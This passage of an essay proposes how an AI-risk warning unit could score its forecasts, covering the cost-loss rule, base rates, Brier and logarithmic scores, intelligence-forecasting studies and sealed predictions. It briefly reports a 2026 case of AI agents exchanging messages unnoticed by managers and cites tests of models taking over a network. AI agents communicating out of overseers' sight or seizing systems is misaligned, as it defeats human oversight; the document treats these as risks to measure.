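| Team warns | 18 hits | 98 false alarms | 116 |
| Team does not warn | 2 misses | 882 | 884 |

Only 18 of the 116 alarms are real, or about 16%. The team is good at its job, but dangerous releases are so rare that even a small error rate on harmless ones produces far more false alarms than real ones. "False alarm rate" can mean the share of alarms that are false, which is about five out of six here, or the share of harmless releases that trigger an alarm, which is only 10%. Anyone quoting the term should explain which they mean.

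The share of correct calls is an even worse measure, because this team calls 900 of the 1,000 releases correctly, while a team that never warned about anything would call 980 correctly.

### When an alarm is worth heeding

Whether to act on an alarm that is probably false depends on what acting costs. Weather forecasters use the cost-loss rule, which is to act when the probability of the harm exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss it prevents:

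**Act if p > C / L**

Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!* gives an example in which precautions cost a tenth of the loss they prevent, so people should take them whenever the forecast probability is above 10%.

If precautions against a dangerous model cost 5 and prevent a loss of 100, officials should take them whenever the probability of danger is above 5%. About 16% of the team's alarms are correct, so officials should act on them. Over the 1,000 releases, acting on all 116 alarms costs 580 and the two misses cost 200, for a total of 780. Ignoring the team would cost 2,000, and taking precautions at every release would cost 5,000.

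The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how common dangerous releases are. If only five releases in 1,000 were dangerous, the same team would average 4.5 hits and 99.5 false alarms. Only about 4% of its alarms would be real, and officials would do better to ignore them, even though the team would be as skilled as before.

How likely a threat must be to justify action also depends on who receives the warning. A software company that can fix a flaw in an afternoon should act on a much lower probability than a hospital that would have to replace its scanners. If the unit publishes its probability, each of them can apply the rule to its own costs, which a simple alarm does not allow.

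All this assumes that people keep responding to alarms. In *The boy who cried wolf* (2004), Roulston and Smith retell the fable as a cost-loss problem and suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. They conclude that if false alarms make people less willing to respond, the forecaster can do more good by setting the warning threshold above C / L.

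Suppose the AI team could adopt a stricter standard that catches 60% of dangerous releases and flags only 2% of harmless ones. If officials acted on every alarm, the total cost would be higher under the stricter standard (958) than under the looser one (780). But if officials tired of false alarms and acted on only half of all alarms under the looser standard, compared with 90% under the stricter one, the total cost would be 1,390 under the looser standard and 1,062 under the stricter one.

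The stricter standard produces eight misses instead of two. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, warn that agencies under political attack tend to loosen their standard for warnings after a miss and tighten it after a false alarm, without getting better at telling real threats from harmless ones. To reduce both kinds of error, a unit needs better tests or better judgement, and only a long record can show whether it has them.

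### What scoring found in intelligence work

*Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied 1,514 forecasts by 15 analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a numerical probability in internal drafts but left these numbers out of the finished reports. One forecast gave a one in ten chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Two experts from outside the analysts' division then established what had happened.

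The analysts' forecasts were very good. Their Brier score was 0.074, which is 0.240 for uncertainty, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their main fault was underconfidence, which was worse on harder questions and questions that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes calculated that a simple correction, such as changing every 75% to 90%, would have cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and real frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

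Tetlock and Mellers doubted that the questions had been hard enough. More than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, which requires being nearly certain and right, and 96% concerned outcomes less than a year away. The experts had also rated each question's difficulty after learning the answer. In *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes responded to the concern about easy questions with a larger sample of 3,622 forecasts, and found no sign that easy topics explained the analysts' success.

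Other officials, by contrast, seem overconfident. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports on surveys of 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. The officials estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time, and those they thought 10% likely were true 32% of the time. They were therefore overconfident in both directions, but especially prone to believing false statements. Two minutes of training reduced the overconfidence significantly.

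The two results are compatible because the surveys measured quick intuition, while the Canadian analysts had time, managers who checked their work and a reputation to protect. Mandel and Barnes advise other organizations not to copy their correction without studying their own forecasts first. If an AI unit made its forecasts more extreme because Canadian analysts had been too timid, it could make already inaccurate forecasts worse.

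### The dispute over crowds and analysts

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament. It selected five university and industry teams, according to Good Authority's *Does anyone make accurate geopolitical predictions*. The Good Judgment Project, led by Tetlock and Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers and won the tournament.

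In November 2013, a Washington Post columnist wrote that the best of these forecasters did about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret intercepts. Many people repeated this as proof that superforecasters beat professional analysts. In IARPA's own comparison, which covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014, the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the analysts' prediction market. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's probability.

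In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), the research consultancy Arb disputed the popular reading. The project's best method gave more weight to forecasters with good records and then pushed the combined forecast closer to 0 or 100%. The analysts' market had few traders and used neither adjustment. When the volunteers also used a prediction market, they did about as well as the analysts, and a plain average of the volunteers' forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. Arb therefore attributes part of the 34.7% to the method of combining forecasts.

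Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, who work for the company that grew out of the project, accept that nobody has directly compared superforecasters with analysts. The winning method drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. They add that the same method did about as well the following year as a market of only superforecasters, which is indirect evidence in the superforecasters' favour. So a government can get good forecasts from people without secret information if it combines their forecasts well, but nobody has shown that secret information is useless.

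A second comparison went wrong because intelligence reports rarely contain numbers. *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market* (Stastny and Lehner, 2018) tested whether the analysts' market was more accurate than ordinary reports. Five analysts read the reports and estimated the probabilities that the writers had meant to convey. The market's Brier score was 0.188, and the score for the five analysts' estimates was 0.252.

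But the readers had given their own forecasts first, and *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (Mandel, 2019) found that these had probably influenced how they read the reports. The reports looked more accurate when their readers were better forecasters. The readers' own forecasts scored 0.194, almost the same as the market's. The original study therefore could not establish how accurate the reports were. An AI unit can avoid this problem by stating its own probabilities.

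### Degrees of success

A Brier score measures only the forecast, and even a good forecast may not reach anyone who will use it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) proposes grading a warning separately on three dimensions: analytical (whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time), process (whether the warning reached the right people), and political (whether those people took it seriously and considered what to do). Each dimension gets one of five grades: full success, near success, moderate success or failure, significant failure, and complete failure.

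| Case | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 in Britain | Significant failure | Complete failure | Significant failure |
| Russian interference in the 2016 US election | Full success | Significant failure | Moderate success or failure |
| EU warning before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 | Moderate success or failure | Near success | Significant failure |

The grades are useful because they show where a warning failed. In 2015 American agencies knew that Russian hackers had got into the Democratic National Committee's computers. An FBI agent phoned the committee, and the operator put the call through to the general help desk. The committee took nine months to cooperate fully, and better analysis would not have changed that. Before the annexation of Crimea, the foreign ministers of Poland and Sweden warned their EU colleagues directly, but many dismissed them as too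 hostile to Russia.

The same grades would show different faults in two of the AI cases from 2026. A reviewer would probably mark OpenAI down on process, because its early discovery that agents were exchanging messages did not reach the managers who needed it. The reviewer would mark the June warning about Fable 5 down on analysis, because nobody had yet compared the model with weaker ones.

Ikani's grades are matters of opinion, and a reviewer who knows a disaster followed will tend to be harsh on the people who doubted the warning. Ikani partly allows for this by letting officials reject a warning on its merits without failing the political test. An AI unit could reduce this bias further by having two outsiders grade officials' handling of each warning before anyone knows whether it came true.

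### Why warnings are hard to score

#### Vague wording

Vague words mislead readers at the time and make a forecast impossible to score afterwards. In 1961 the American general who assessed the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs thought it had about a 30% chance of success. The written advice to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took as encouraging. About 16% of the Canadian forecasts were worded too imprecisely to be given a number, and about 20% of those with numbers were too unclear for the experts to tell whether the event had happened.

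Tetlock's remedy is the clairvoyance test, which a question passes if someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what the writer meant. "AI will soon make serious cyberattacks much easier" fails the test. "An open-weight model will take over the Zero Energy network in at least five of ten runs by 30 June 2027" comes close to passing, once the unit specifies the tools and the computing budget.

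#### Rare events

A unit that puts the yearly chance of a biological attack at 1% may wait decades to see one. If the true chance were 2%, the unit would need roughly 1,000 separate forecasts of this kind to have a good chance of detecting the error. The Brier score hardly helps, because when the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who says 1% can expect a score of 0.0099, while one who says the attack is impossible can expect 0.0100.

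The Brier score also counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. Tetlock and Mellers observe that analysts whose only mistake was missing World War III should not expect public praise. A logarithmic score separates bad misses more clearly. It is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. If the attack comes, forecasters who had said 10% and 1% get similar Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.98, but their logarithmic scores are −2.3 and −4.6, so the second is twice as bad.

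No scoring formula can make up for a lack of attacks to score, so the better solution is to forecast capabilities as well. A unit can make dozens of forecasts a year about test results, laboratory trials and the progress of open models, and learn most of the answers within months. Good scores on capability forecasts would be only weak evidence that the unit understands attackers, so the two kinds of forecast need separate scores.

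#### Secrecy

The unit can seal any forecast that would help attackers if published immediately. It runs the text and a long random number through a standard program that produces a short code, then publishes the code with the date. Nobody can work out the forecast from the code. When the unit later releases the text and the random number, anyone can run the same program and check that the code matches. Changing even one word of the forecast would produce a different code.

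A unit could still cheat by sealing one forecast that an attack will happen and another that it won't, then opening only the one that turns out right. To prevent this, it should number its sealed forecasts, give readable copies to an outsider on the day it seals them, and commit to opening all of them.

#### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Ikani quotes an earlier writer's remark that "most successful warnings appear to be false alarms", because they give people time to stop the threat. This can make a good unit score badly. Suppose a unit issues 20 warnings, each putting the chance of an attack at 80%, and 16 of the attacks would have happened if nobody had prepared, which would have given the unit a Brier score of 0.16. If defenders believe the warnings and prevent 12 of those 16 attacks, only four happen and the score is 0.52, which is worse than the 0.25 the unit would have scored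 by saying 50% every time.

The unit can instead make its forecast conditional on nobody building a new defence: "If the software's maker has not issued a fix by 1 March, there is an 80% chance that criminals will exploit this flaw by 1 June." If the fix appears in time, the judge sets the forecast aside. This is fairer, but it loses information. Mandel and Barnes left conditional forecasts, which made up 15% of the judgements in the reports, out of their study.

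Defenders' responses also bias the scoring, because defenders are likely to respond most to the warnings that seem most convincing. The forecasts left to score will therefore include too many that nobody believed. Attacks blocked by a new defence can fill part of the gap, because they still confirm that somebody tried. Investigators can also set up decoy computers that lack the new defence and record whether attackers go after them. Neither method works if the defence deters attackers from trying, or for biological attacks, where nobody can leave a decoy undefended.

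### A scoring protocol for an AI unit

Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed that analysts enter their main judgements in a database, which would prompt somebody to record the outcome on the right date. An AI unit could do the same, and could also write a set of forecasting questions before it tests a model and give a probability for each.

| Question | Deadline | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Will the new model take over Zero Energy in at least five of ten runs? | End of testing | The test records |
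| Will an open-weight model do the same with the same tools and budget? | 30 June 2027 | A repeat of the test by AISI |
| If a flaw that the unit reports has no fix after 60 days, will anyone try to exploit it in the next 120? | 180 days after the report | Incident reports and decoy computers |
| Will criminals carry out a ransomware attack in which AI agents do every step without human direction? | 31 December 2027 | A published finding by the NCSC or the FBI |

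An outsider should choose some of the questions, because a unit that chooses them all can improve its score by asking easy ones. The outsider should also rate how hard each question is before anyone knows the answer, as Tetlock and Mellers recommend. The questions have to include tests that the unit expects the model to fail, or the record will cover only alarming subjects.

The forecasting questions should have a range of deadlines. Those that close within three months give the unit quick feedback, while those that run for a year or two show whether its warnings come early enough for defences that take a long time to put in place. The unit may change its probabilities as it learns more, but the judge should score the forecasts that stood on fixed dates, such as 12, six and three months before the deadline. Otherwise a unit could earn a good score by correcting itself on the last day.

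The judge should not work for the unit, its company or any agency that could gain from a particular answer. Two people should separately decide the outcomes of at least a sample of questions. Mandel and Barnes's experts did this for 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them. Even careful judges will therefore disagree on some outcomes, and the unit should publish how often they do.

A Brier score means little by itself, so the unit's score should be compared with those of other forecasts made on the same questions on the same day. One comparison should be a simple trend line, which would have beaten most people's forecasts of AI progress in 2025 and 2026. If the unit scores 0.12 and the trend line 0.18, the unit's error is a third smaller. Another comparison should be a panel of superforecasters, and a third could be AI models. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*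 (Lu, 2025) found that on 464 questions the best models beat the human crowd but were well behind a group of expert forecasters. By summer 2026 that gap had nearly closed, so AI forecasts are now cheap to get and hard to beat.

The comparison can also show whether the offensive testing is worth paying for. The organizers would randomly divide the superforecasters into two groups and show the unit's test results to only one. If that group scored 0.14 and the other 0.20, the difference of 0.06 would measure how much the test results improved the forecasts.

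Once a year, the unit would publish every closed forecast, with separate Brier scores for capability and misuse. It would also publish its calibration, its usable lead times, and its hits, misses and false alarms at a warning threshold announced in advance. The first year's results would be only weak evidence of the unit's accuracy. If the unit gives each of 30 events a 70% chance, about 21 should happen, but anything from 16 to 26 could easily occur by chance. Several units could reach firmer conclusions sooner by pooling their results, provided they had used the same questions.

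Sensitive forecasts would stay sealed until a date set in advance, perhaps two years later. If a flaw were still unfixed then, the unit could ask the judge for an extension, and the judge would publish the number granted. Meanwhile, a judge with a security clearance could score the sealed forecasts and include them in the yearly averages, so that a unit could not improve its published record by keeping its mistakes secret.
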